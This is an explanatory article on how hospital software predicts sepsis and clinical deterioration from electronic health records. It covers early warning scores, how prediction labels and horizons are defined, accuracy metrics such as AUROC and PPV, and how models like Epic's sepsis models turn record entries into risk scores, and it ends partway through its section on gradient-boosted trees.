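# Black-box models that predict sepsis and clinical deterioration from hospital records

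## Sepsis, deterioration and the hospital early warning score

A hospital early warning score estimates how likely a patient is to become dangerously ill in the coming hours or days. Nurses have long calculated these scores by hand from a few measurements, such as pulse and blood pressure. Many hospitals now also use software that calculates them from the electronic health record (EHR), which holds each patient's time-stamped measurements, test results, orders, drugs and notes. Some of these programs predict sepsis, and others predict any rapid worsening. They often use far more inputs than a person could add up, and the nurse or doctor who receives the score usually cannot see what produced it.

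### Sepsis

In sepsis, the body's dysregulated response to an infection causes life-threatening organ dysfunction. The infection may start in the lungs, the bladder, the gut or a wound. The response makes blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure drops, and the kidneys, lungs or brain begin to fail. Septic shock, in which the circulation itself fails, carries a higher risk of death. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the main international treatment guideline, gives figures of about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year worldwide. For the United States, CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news report from an infectious disease centre, gives at least 1.7 million adult cases and at least 350,000 adult deaths in hospital a year.

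Treatment consists of antibiotics, fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure and, where possible, removal of the source of infection, for instance by draining an abscess. While a patient waits for these, the infection spreads and organs keep failing. The amount of harm from each hour of delay is less certain. CIDRAP repeats the common figure that an hour's delay can reduce survival by 8%, but gives no source. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, which lists the 2026 recommendations, calls for antibiotics ideally within one hour of recognition when a patient has shock or probable sepsis, but grades the evidence for that limit as very low in certainty. Prescott and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 872 emergency patients in which a one-hour treatment protocol brought antibiotics forward by 73 minutes. The estimated risk of death fell by 19%,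 but the confidence interval ran from a 52% reduction to a 39% increase.

Sepsis is hard to treat quickly because it is hard to recognise. Its early signs include fever and a fast heartbeat, which also accompany many other conditions, and no single blood test can confirm it or rule it out. The group that wrote the current definition in 2016 said, in a passage quoted in *Sepsis Definitions*, that no simple clinical, laboratory or imaging feature uniquely identifies a septic patient. The 2026 guideline therefore sorts patients into definite, probable, possible and unlikely sepsis. "Possible" means that another diagnosis is also likely. For such a patient, if there is no shock, the guideline suggests a rapid investigation, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. Where infection looks unlikely, it suggests withholding antibiotics and watching the patient closely. Doctors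 can't simply treat everyone who might have sepsis, because needless antibiotics promote resistance and too much fluid can do harm.

### Deterioration and the rapid response team

Sepsis is one of several reasons why a patient on an ordinary ward may suddenly get worse. Bleeding, a clot in the lungs or a failing heart can look much the same at a glance. Over some hours, breathing and pulse quicken, blood pressure falls, and the patient needs more oxygen or becomes confused. Clinicians call this deterioration, or decompensation, and researchers usually record it by its outcome, which may be death, cardiac arrest, organ support or an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

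In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) examined 362,926 adult stays at seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. In 4.6% of them, the patient died on a ward or went straight from a ward to intensive care. Many of the other patients will also have an unusual reading at some point, because pain, anxiety and climbing stairs all raise the pulse. Staff are often slow to call for help when a patient gets worse, and Edelson and colleagues note that these delays are associated with more deaths and longer stays.

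Many hospitals have a rapid response team for these patients, which British hospitals call a critical care outreach team. Its members have intensive care skills and come to the bedside when ward staff call. They examine the patient, start treatment and decide whether the patient should move to a unit with closer monitoring. The Royal College of Physicians, whose scoring system much of Britain uses, recommends in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) that such teams be available around the clock and have no other duties. At four of the seven Yale hospitals, the team's nurses received automatic alerts on mobile devices, so they didn't have to wait for a call from the ward. A team can be at only one bedside at a time, so it can't attend to another patient while it responds to a false alarm.

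### Scores that people add up by hand

The oldest of the common tools dates from 1992, when a consensus conference defined the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). A patient has SIRS, as *Recent advances in understanding and managing sepsis* sets out, on meeting at least two of four criteria:

- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a low level of carbon dioxide in the blood
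- an abnormally high or low white blood cell count, or many immature white cells

Sepsis then meant SIRS plus an infection, but burns, pancreatitis and surgery can also cause SIRS. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* describes the old definition as sensitive but poor at identifying the patients who would develop organ failure or die.

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which European intensive care specialists published in 1996, measures organ damage instead of inflammation. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, SOFA grades the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24. The 2016 definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, identifies organ dysfunction by a rise of two or more points in an infected patient's score. Researchers still disagree over how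 to label sepsis cases from hospital records. A 2025 revision, SOFA-2, keeps the six organ systems and changes several cut-offs.

SOFA needs laboratory results, and staff outside intensive care rarely calculate it. The Sepsis-3 group therefore offered a bedside version, quick SOFA (qSOFA). *The Central Role of the Inflammatory Response in Understanding the Heterogeneity* lists its three criteria: an altered mental state, a systolic (upper) blood pressure of 100 or less, and at least 22 breaths a minute. Meeting two of the three counts as a warning. The 2026 guideline recommends against using qSOFA as the only screening tool and prefers SIRS, NEWS, NEWS2 or the related Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). According to NEJM Clinician's summary, this is because qSOFA is less sensitive.

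The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) covers all kinds of acute illness. The Royal College of Physicians launched it in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. A nurse takes six routine measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. The nurse scores each from 0 to 3 points according to how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen.

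This example uses an invented patient who is breathing ordinary air two days after a hip operation. The points below follow the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 a minute | 1 |
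| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.3°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

A total of 5 or 6 should prompt an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or an acute care nurse, and a total of 7 or more should prompt an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. If the nurse gives this patient oxygen and the saturation rises to 97%, the patient loses one point for saturation but gains two for receiving oxygen, which brings the total to 7. The same patient meets three SIRS criteria, which is enough for a positive screen, but only one qSOFA criterion, which is not enough.

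The college says that NEWS should not be used for children under 16 or pregnant women, and that it may be misleading in patients with spinal cord injuries. The score is an aid to judgement, and a clinician who is worried about a patient should escalate whatever the total. The college advises clinicians to "think sepsis" when a patient with a suspected infection scores 5 or more.

### How to measure whether a score works

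To turn a score into an alarm, someone must pick a threshold, the value above which staff must act or the software alerts them. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and the score crosses the threshold for 30 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the event whom it flags, is 60%. If the score stays below the threshold for 855 of the 950 patients who will not deteriorate, its specificity, the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag, is 90%.

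Those figures sound respectable, but the remaining 95 healthy-enough patients set off the alarm as well. Staff receive 125 alerts and 30 of them are right. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who really have the event, is 24%. If only 10 patients in the 1,000 were going to deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 6 true alarms and 99 false ones, a PPV of just under 6%. In general, where p is the proportion of patients who will have the event:

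PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more well ones. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who will have the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who will not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that in the original study SOFA-2 predicted death with an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.77 for the older SOFA. This means SOFA-2 ranks about two more of every 100 such pairs correctly.

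The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. If the event is rare enough, a model with a high AUROC can still overwhelm a ward with false alarms. The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the event occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. A model that predicted half of each patient's true risk would rank patients correctly but be badly calibrated.

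### The computed systems

A nurse might calculate NEWS every few hours, while the sepsis models included in the record system from Epic, the largest American EHR company, update the score every 15 minutes for every patient in the emergency department or a hospital bed. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, trace the spread of automated sepsis tools to the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's strong recommendation that hospitals screen for sepsis. Epic released the first version of its model in 2018 and a rebuilt one in 2022. The table lists these and other systems that recur in the research.

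| System | Developer | Target | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model (ESM v1, ESM v2) | Epic | Sepsis | Emergency department and inpatient beds |
| Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) | Epic | Deterioration | Wards |
| TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) | Johns Hopkins; sold by Bayesian Health | Sepsis | Emergency department and wards |
| COMPOSER | University of California San Diego | Sepsis | Emergency department |
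| Sepsis Watch | Duke University | Sepsis | Emergency department |
| eCART | University of Chicago; sold by AgileMD | Deterioration | Wards |
| Rothman Index | PeraHealth | Deterioration (a lower score means a sicker patient) | Wards |
| CHARTwatch | Unity Health Toronto | Deterioration | General medicine wards |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Kaiser Permanente Northern California | Deterioration | Wards |
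| Sepsis ImmunoScore | Prenosis | Sepsis | Emergency and hospital patients with suspected infection |

Epic's sepsis models are the most widely used. Wong and colleagues report that, by Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using ESM v2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed national survey answers from 2,203 hospitals for 2025 and estimated that 69% used some kind of predictive model. About 70% reported using AI to predict inpatients' risks, which include falls as well as sepsis.

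Among hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, but only 71% had evaluated all or most, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had checked accuracy. For bias, the shares were 74% and 57%. An earlier analysis of the 2023 survey by Paige Nong and colleagues, summarised by the University of Minnesota in 2025, put accuracy checks at 61% and bias checks at 44%. These are close to Chang and colleagues' 2023 figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models (63% and 44%), so the two analyses conflict less than they seem to. All these figures are self-reported, typically by a chief information officer, and only about half of the hospitals replied to the 2024 survey.

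A nurse on a night shift can see within seconds which measurements produced a NEWS of 6. Two points are for breathing and one is for temperature, and the nurse can recount the breathing rate if it may be wrong. Suppose the screen instead shows a sepsis score of 30 for a patient who looks much as he did at midnight. That score is not a count of anything the nurse can check at the bedside. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with ESM v2, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The nurse has to decide whether to wake a doctor, and the doctor whether to start antibiotics, without knowing why the score is high.

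## What event is predicted, and how far ahead

A sepsis score of 30 means little unless the reader knows which event the model predicts and over what period. Developers train the model on past patients whom a rule has sorted into cases and non-cases, and they call this classification the label. The prediction horizon is the period after each score within which the event must occur for the prediction to count as correct. Two companies' "sepsis predictors" can differ in both the event and the horizon.

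### When sepsis begins

No test shows when an infection becomes sepsis, so researchers infer the time from what staff measured and did. Wong and colleagues translated the Sepsis-3 definition into two criteria that can be checked in the patient's record. Suspected infection requires a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, with the first dose between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. Organ dysfunction requires a two-point rise in the SOFA score between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. Onset is the first time the patient meets the criteria.

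The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a rule called the Adult Sepsis Event to count sepsis cases consistently across hospitals. It requires a blood culture, at least four consecutive days of antibiotics starting within two calendar days of the culture, and a sign of organ failure in the same period. Patients who die or move to another hospital early can qualify with fewer days of antibiotics. The signs of organ failure are cruder than SOFA's and include a first dose of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), the start of mechanical ventilation, and a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Onset is the earliest date on which any of the qualifying events took place, with no hour specified.

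Billing codes are simpler still. Hospital coders assign them after discharge, and a code covers the whole stay, so a developer has to take the time of onset from somewhere else. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic built the first version of its model on stays billed as sepsis, and dated onset to the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model at Michigan, objected that billing habits vary between hospitals, and pointed out that a model built this way learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians recognise and when. He thought Epic's analysis used a different definition of onset, not that it was wrong.

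The rules can give very different results for the same patient. In a hypothetical case, a woman is recovering from bowel surgery, with a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL and a SOFA score of 0.

- Monday, 21:00: she has a fever, and her mean blood pressure falls to 66 mmHg, which adds one SOFA point.
- Monday, 23:00: a doctor orders blood cultures.
- Tuesday, 01:00: a nurse gives the first dose of antibiotics, and the course continues for six days.
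- Tuesday, 06:00: her creatinine comes back at 2.1, which adds two more SOFA points.

| Rule | Onset |
|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 from the record | Tuesday, 06:00 |
| CDC Adult Sepsis Event | Monday, the date of the culture |
| Billing code, dated by the first order | Monday, 23:00, if the coder enters sepsis; otherwise no case |
| A physician reading the chart afterwards | Perhaps Monday, 21:00 |

Suppose the software alerts staff at 02:00 on Tuesday. The alert is four hours early under the Sepsis-3 rule, although the doctor ordered cultures three hours before it and the patient has already received antibiotics. It is three hours late under the billing rule. If the doctors stop the antibiotics on Wednesday because they have found another explanation, the patient no longer counts as a case under the CDC rule but still does under Sepsis-3.

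Now suppose that nobody suspects an infection, so the patient receives no culture or antibiotics and dies on Wednesday. Neither record-based rule can count her, and a coder is unlikely to bill for a diagnosis that no doctor wrote down. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out any patient with sepsis who never received treatment for it. An early warning could matter most for these patients, but if the software flagged her on Monday and staff dismissed the alert, the evaluation would count it as a false alarm. If the software also missed her, the evaluation would not count the error.

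Physicians who review charts can find some of these patients. Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS, used chart review to get clearance for its Sepsis Flagging Device from the US Food and Drug Administration. A computer first excluded stays with no sign of infection and organ dysfunction, and physicians then read the rest to decide whether and when sepsis began (FDA, 2026). Chart review is slow, which helps explain why that study covered 7,732 stays while Wong and colleagues' study covered 227,091. Reviewers also depend on what staff chose to measure and write down.

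### What counts as deterioration

The time of a death is undisputed, but deaths on ordinary wards are rare, and a label made only of deaths would omit the patients whom treatment saved. Developers therefore combine several outcomes. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, Sadanandan (2026) labelled each hour of intensive care positive if the patient died, started a vasopressor or started invasive ventilation in the next 24 hours. Staying on a ventilator did not count as a new event. Only 2.8% of the hourly samples were positive.

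On ordinary wards, the labels depend more on staff decisions. Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, counted cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care and calls to the rapid response team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Of the 5,114 events, 52% were calls to the team. By contrast, *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) defines "decompensation" as a new fast heart rate, low blood pressure or low oxygen level within 90 minutes. A few litres of oxygen may be enough to correct a low oxygen level.

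Transfer to intensive care is the most common component of the predicted outcome, but it depends on a doctor's decision and a free bed as well as on how sick the patient is. When the unit is full, doctors may keep a patient on the ward whom they would otherwise have moved, and the record then shows no event. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, object to an earlier model that predicted any transfer, because that label reflects clinicians' judgement and the unit's occupancy and staffing. For their own model, F-WIN, they counted a transfer only if, within 12 hours of it, the child died or needed intubation, new non-invasive ventilation or drugs to support the circulation. Of 72,419 ward stays at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, 816 (1.1%) met this definition.

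Under the stricter label, a child who moves to intensive care early and recovers without any of those treatments no longer counts as a case, even though the transfer may be why the child recovered. Tweedy and colleagues left such children out of their main evaluation, but software on a real ward would have to score them.

A model can also predict some events in a composite outcome much better than others. Arvelo and colleagues combined the Epic Deterioration Index with a model that uses clinicians' pager messages. For events within 12 hours, the combination had an AUROC of 0.80 overall, 0.95 for cardiac arrest, 0.84 for transfers and 0.73 for rapid response calls. Rapid response calls may be harder to predict because they depend on who is on duty and how worried they are, or patients who arrest may have more abnormal readings beforehand.

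Even a label based on laboratory results depends on staff ordering the test. *NECA* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a kidney event as a high creatinine or urea result after the first six hours in intensive care. If nobody repeats the test, the patient is recorded as having had no event.

### Horizon and lead time

Let t be the hour at which the software issues a score and τ the hour at which the event begins. For a horizon of h hours, the label y is:

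y = 1 if t < τ ≤ t + h, and y = 0 otherwise

A patient who never has the event gets τ = ∞, so every label for that patient is 0. *SepsisLens* (2026), an experimental model for intensive care, estimates the risk of sepsis for horizons of 3, 6 and 12 hours from the same hourly record.

Developers choose the horizon before they train the model and measure lead time afterwards. Lead time is the gap between the first alert and either the event or the moment the care team recognises the illness. A model with a 24-hour horizon may alert staff 20 hours before one patient's sepsis and 20 minutes before another's, and both alerts count as correct. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* describes an intensive care model by Moor and colleagues that identified 80% of the patients who developed sepsis, a median of 3.7 hours before onset. For ESM v2, the median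 lead time ranged from about 2 to 10 hours across four health systems.

Researchers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) defines the horizon as the lead time at which a model aims to anticipate sepsis, which makes it a fixed distance from the event. Tweedy and colleagues tested F-WIN this way, scoring each child once at exactly 24, 12 or 8 hours before the transfer. The AUROC was 0.91 at 24 hours, 0.92 at 12 and 0.93 at 8. The 24-hour result is harder to achieve than the same figure in a test that counts any event within 24 hours, because some of the correct scores in such a test come from the last hour, when the patient may already look ill. However, F-WIN's scoring times were set by counting back from a known transfer, which ward staff can't do in advance.

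### From four hours to three days

Most models with short horizons predict sepsis. Wong and colleagues evaluated ESM v2 over 4 hours, 12 hours and the whole stay. *Clin-JEPA* (2026), an experimental model for intensive care, predicts sepsis over the next 8 hours, a composite of deterioration events over 24 hours and kidney failure over 48 hours. The available data sometimes limit how far ahead a model can predict. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* uses a 90-minute horizon for sepsis because most cases in its emergency department records met the criteria within two hours of admission.

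The two sepsis products with a 24-hour claim assess patients at different times. Bayesian Health's device recalculates the risk within an hour of new data, for any adult in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Sepsis ImmunoScore gives a single result after a doctor has ordered a blood culture, so it cannot give a warning before that order. Both products are meant to identify patients who already have sepsis as well as those about to develop it. In the Bayesian Health study, a flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after onset, so some of the correct flags may have come after onset.

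Three models have prediction windows of up to 48 hours, and two of them produce a single score at a natural decision point. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) used data from the first four hours of children's emergency visits in five American health systems. Its models predicted suspected infection with organ dysfunction, or death, within 48 hours of arrival, so the predictions cover about 44 hours after data collection ends. In 719,298 later visits, the better model had an AUROC of 0.94. Its positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of sepsis, was between 4.7 and 6.2. If 2 in 1,000 children were going to develop sepsis, a ratio of 6 would raise a flagged child's risk to about 12 in 1,000.

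In *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission using machine learning*, Cheng, Hsu and colleagues (2026) scored adults in Taiwan when they were assigned a ward bed. The predicted event was cardiac arrest, mechanical ventilation or transfer to intensive care within 48 hours. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.87 at the two hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.82 at a third, where NEWS reached 0.67. The event rate at the third hospital was 1.5%. Patients at the first two hospitals averaged about 32 hours in the emergency department, so the model had far more data than it would have where patients move to a ward quickly.

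CHARTwatch, the third 48-hour model, updates its score every hour on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports that its AUROC for death or transfer to intensive care within 48 hours was 0.63 in a trial period, when the software ran without alerting anyone, and 0.75 in the first 19 months of use. Adding moves to a higher-care unit or to palliative care to the label raised the trial figure to 0.79, so the same scores for the same patients look weak or fairly good depending on the label. The team chose the alert threshold using outcomes over the whole stay. They aimed for 40% of alerted patients to have one of the four outcomes, and in use 27% did.

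A search found no hospital system that claims a 72-hour horizon, though one may exist. The closest match is a mortality model by Ye and colleagues, described in *Has the Flood Entered the Basement?*, a review of machine learning in laboratory medicine. The model scored patients once a day and marked 99 of 11,762 as high risk. Of those 99, 68 died, between one and seven days after the warning. The model missed the other 187 deaths. Seven days was the longest lead time among its correct warnings, and future patients may get less warning or none. Very long lead times can also be coincidental. At one hospital, a quarter of ESM v2's correct alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis, early enough that some may have reflected a different problem.

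### Why a longer horizon makes more alerts count as right

The longer the prediction window, the more patients have the event within it. In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, 10.1% of eligible intensive care patients had a new kidney event within 6 hours and 37.3% within 42 hours. A random alarm would therefore be right about 10% of the time with the 6-hour window and 37% with the 42-hour window.

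Arvelo and colleagues' results for the Epic Deterioration Index show the same effect in a working product. They kept the threshold at 60 and changed only the horizon:

| Horizon | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.0% | 0.79 |
| 12 hours | 3.6% | 0.77 |
| 24 hours | 8.2% | 0.75 |

The 6-hour PPV is uncertain (confidence interval 0.2% to 2.2%), but the rise in PPV with a longer horizon is expected, because more patients have the event within a longer window. ESM v2's PPV also rises, from 2–4% at 4 hours to 13–26% over the whole stay. The AUROC falls because a longer horizon includes patients who do not yet show signs, and they are harder to distinguish from patients who will stay well.

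With a longer prediction window, staff know less about when the event will happen. A correct 6-hour alert means that someone should see the patient this shift, while a correct 48-hour alert could be followed by a cardiac arrest ten minutes later or a transfer two days later.

### What a nurse can do with 48 hours

A nurse who reads that a patient is likely to deteriorate "within 48 to 72 hours" should not assume that the danger begins two days from now, because the labels of all the 48-hour models above include events in the first hour. She should go to the bedside, repeat the measurements and call for help if they are bad, just as she would for a shorter horizon.

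If the measurements are unremarkable, the score is no reason to start treatment. A doctor can't drain an abscess that hasn't formed, and antibiotics for an infection that may never develop carry the same risks as any unnecessary course. But a long horizon can change how staff plan care. At St. Michael's, staff are supposed to take vital signs every four hours after a high-risk alert. Charge nurses receive the risk groups twice a day and try to assign high-risk patients to experienced nurses, without giving several to one nurse. The palliative care team also receives a daily list and asks the patients' doctors whether a consultation would help. Pou-Prom and colleagues found that the share of alerts followed by at least four sets of vital signs in 24 hours rose from an average of 65% in the first months to 74% in early 2022.

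Long horizons also suit other decisions. Staff get Cheng and colleagues' score while they can still choose a more closely monitored bed, and Tweedy and colleagues chose 24 hours so that children could move to intensive care in daytime, with a proper handover. *Early Warning Index for Patient Deteriorations in Hospitals* (Bertsimas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a 24-hour score that appears at 8 am to suit doctors' rounds. But the score uses data only up to midnight, so a third of the period has passed before anyone reads it.

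*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* concludes that models tied to specific actions are more likely to improve outcomes than scores with no clear response. A prediction that an event will occur within 48 to 72 hours can justify closer observation and a different staffing plan, if the hospital has defined both. Otherwise, each nurse has to work out how often to check the patient and when it is safe to stop.

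## How hundreds of record entries become one risk score

The label and the horizon determine what a score predicts. To calculate the score, software copies a patient's data from the record, turns them into a row of numbers and puts the row through a formula that developers fitted to data from past patients. It may rescale the result before comparing it with the alert threshold. Most sepsis and deterioration models follow these steps, but they differ in their inputs, their formulas and how they handle tests that nobody ordered.

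### From the record to a row of numbers

A record is a list of timestamped events, such as a pulse of 104 at 21:00 or a blood culture order at 23:00. Duke's developers worked with Epic so that their software, Sepsis Watch, could fetch new entries every five minutes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* also describes a monitoring page with daily and weekly averages of the inputs, where a broken data feed would show up as a sudden shift.

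Someone also has to match every input to the right field, because two hospitals with the same record system may store a measurement under different names. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe mapping the inputs of ESM v2 to local equivalents before training it at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group based in Boston.

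Entries arrive at irregular times, so the software condenses them into features, the numbers that the formula uses. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER does this. COMPOSER divides the stay into one-hour slots and takes the median when a slot holds several readings. For each of 34 vital signs and laboratory tests, it then calculates the latest value, the recent slope, the average over the previous 72 hours and the time since the last measurement.

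The woman from the previous section, who was recovering from bowel surgery, can serve as an example. Suppose her creatinine was 0.9 mg/dL at 06:00 on both Sunday and Monday and 2.1 at 06:00 on Tuesday. Some of her features would look like this:

| Feature | Tuesday, 05:00 | Tuesday, 06:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Change from the previous result | 0 | +1.2 |
| Hours since the last creatinine test | 23 | 0 |
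| Blood cultures ordered in the past 24 hours | 1 | 1 |
| Antibiotic doses in the past 24 hours | 1 | 1 |

Her kidneys had probably been getting worse all night, but in the features the whole change happens at 06:00.

Other developers condense the data differently. For vital signs, Sepsis ImmunoScore takes the worst reading of the past six hours, such as the lowest blood pressure or the fastest breathing. For most blood tests, it takes the latest result from the past 24 hours. Sepsis Watch counts the doses of each class of drug given since the previous hour.

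The number of inputs also varies. The FDA summary lists 115 for Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device and 22 for ImmunoScore. The Bayesian Health inputs include the patient's history and other illnesses, the complaint that brought the patient to the emergency department, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures, drugs and requests for specialist consultations. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) lists the ImmunoScore inputs, which are age, six vital signs and 15 blood tests.

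ImmunoScore's shorter list of inputs can be harder to complete. Its 15 blood tests include procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, markers of infection and inflammation that many patients never have measured, and it gives no result without both. Bayesian Health's device uses data that staff collect anyway, but some of its inputs, such as drugs and consultation requests, describe what clinicians did and not how the patient's body is working. ImmunoScore has no such inputs, but it runs only after a doctor has ordered a blood culture, so which patients get a score still depends on a doctor's suspicion.

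### Tests that nobody ordered

At any given hour, many features have no recent measurement. Staff measure lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, in only some patients. COMPOSER reuses the patient's last result, or an average value if the patient has never had the test. ImmunoScore requires 12 of its 22 inputs. If any of the other 10 are missing, it estimates them from the inputs it has. ESM v2 leaves missing values blank, except that at Mass General Brigham a blank entry for oxygen delivery counted as room air. Decision-tree models can handle blanks because each question in a tree can have a branch for patients whose value is missing.

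The score can be erratic when there is very little data. Epic advises hospitals to disregard an ESM v2 score from the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count has not come back. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis in that first hour, before they had a blood count, so they had no usable score in time. Bayesian Health tested its device in simulations by deleting inputs and altering measurements. The FDA summary reports that the device performed as intended but gives no figures.

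Whether a test result is missing can also help predict a patient's risk, which statisticians call informative missingness. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when a patient worries them, so the order suggests a higher risk before the result arrives. The developers of Sepsis Watch used this information in the model described in *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN* (Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017). They gave the model a yes-or-no entry for each laboratory test, recording whether staff had taken a sample since the previous hour.

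COMPOSER's developers wanted to avoid this. How often staff test a patient depends on the hospital's routines as well as on the illness, so a model that relies on testing patterns may fail elsewhere. Their software uses the age of a result only to reduce its influence. It multiplies each value by a weight f, where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number that training sets separately for each variable:

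f = 2 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24))]

A fresh result has a weight of 1. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.09 after three days. The software first rescales every variable to have an average of zero, so an abnormal result is treated as closer to average as it ages.

An emergency physician interviewed for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) believed that blood culture orders weighed heavily in Sepsis Watch, because a call from the Sepsis Watch nurse seemed to follow an hour after every order. The physician may have been right about the model, but the calls could also have come because the patients met Duke's definition of sepsis, which requires a blood culture order. The nurses also call about patients who already meet that definition.

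### Fitting a formula to past patients

Each training example pairs a row of features with its label y, which is 1 or 0. The developers choose a type of formula, and a computer searches for the values that bring the predicted probability p closest to y. A common measure of the error for one example is the log loss:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

For a patient with sepsis, the loss is 0.11 if the predicted probability was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The computer adjusts the formula to reduce the average loss over all examples.

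The developers also have to decide which hours of each stay to use. Futoma and colleagues labelled patients as septic from two hours before the recorded onset to six hours after it, because the recorded time is imprecise. For patients who never had sepsis, Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, cut the record off at a random point in the stay. If they had used the whole record, the model could have scored well just by distinguishing people about to become septic from people about to go home. They trained the model on 80% of the stays, used 10% to choose its settings and kept the last 10% for testing.

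ESM v1 is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each feature x by a fixed coefficient β and adds up the results:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum z is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The second line converts it into a number between 0 and 1. "Penalised" means that training adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the coefficients. This pulls the coefficients towards zero, so the model depends less on patterns that arose by chance in the training data.

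This is close to NEWS in form, but with fitted decimals instead of whole points. Anyone with the list of coefficients could recalculate the score. The drawback is that a given rise in breathing rate adds the same amount to z whether or not blood pressure is also falling, unless the developers add that combination as a separate feature.

### Gradient-boosted trees

ESM v2 replaces the single sum of coefficients with many decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each route through it ends in a number. Training starts from a constant, F₀, which is the log-odds for an average patient. The computer then builds a first tree to correct the errors of that constant, a second tree to correct the errors that remain, and so on:

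Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν × fₘ(x)

Here fₘ is the new tree and ν is a fraction, often 0.1 or less, that limits each tree's influence. After the last tree, the same conversion as in logistic regression turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

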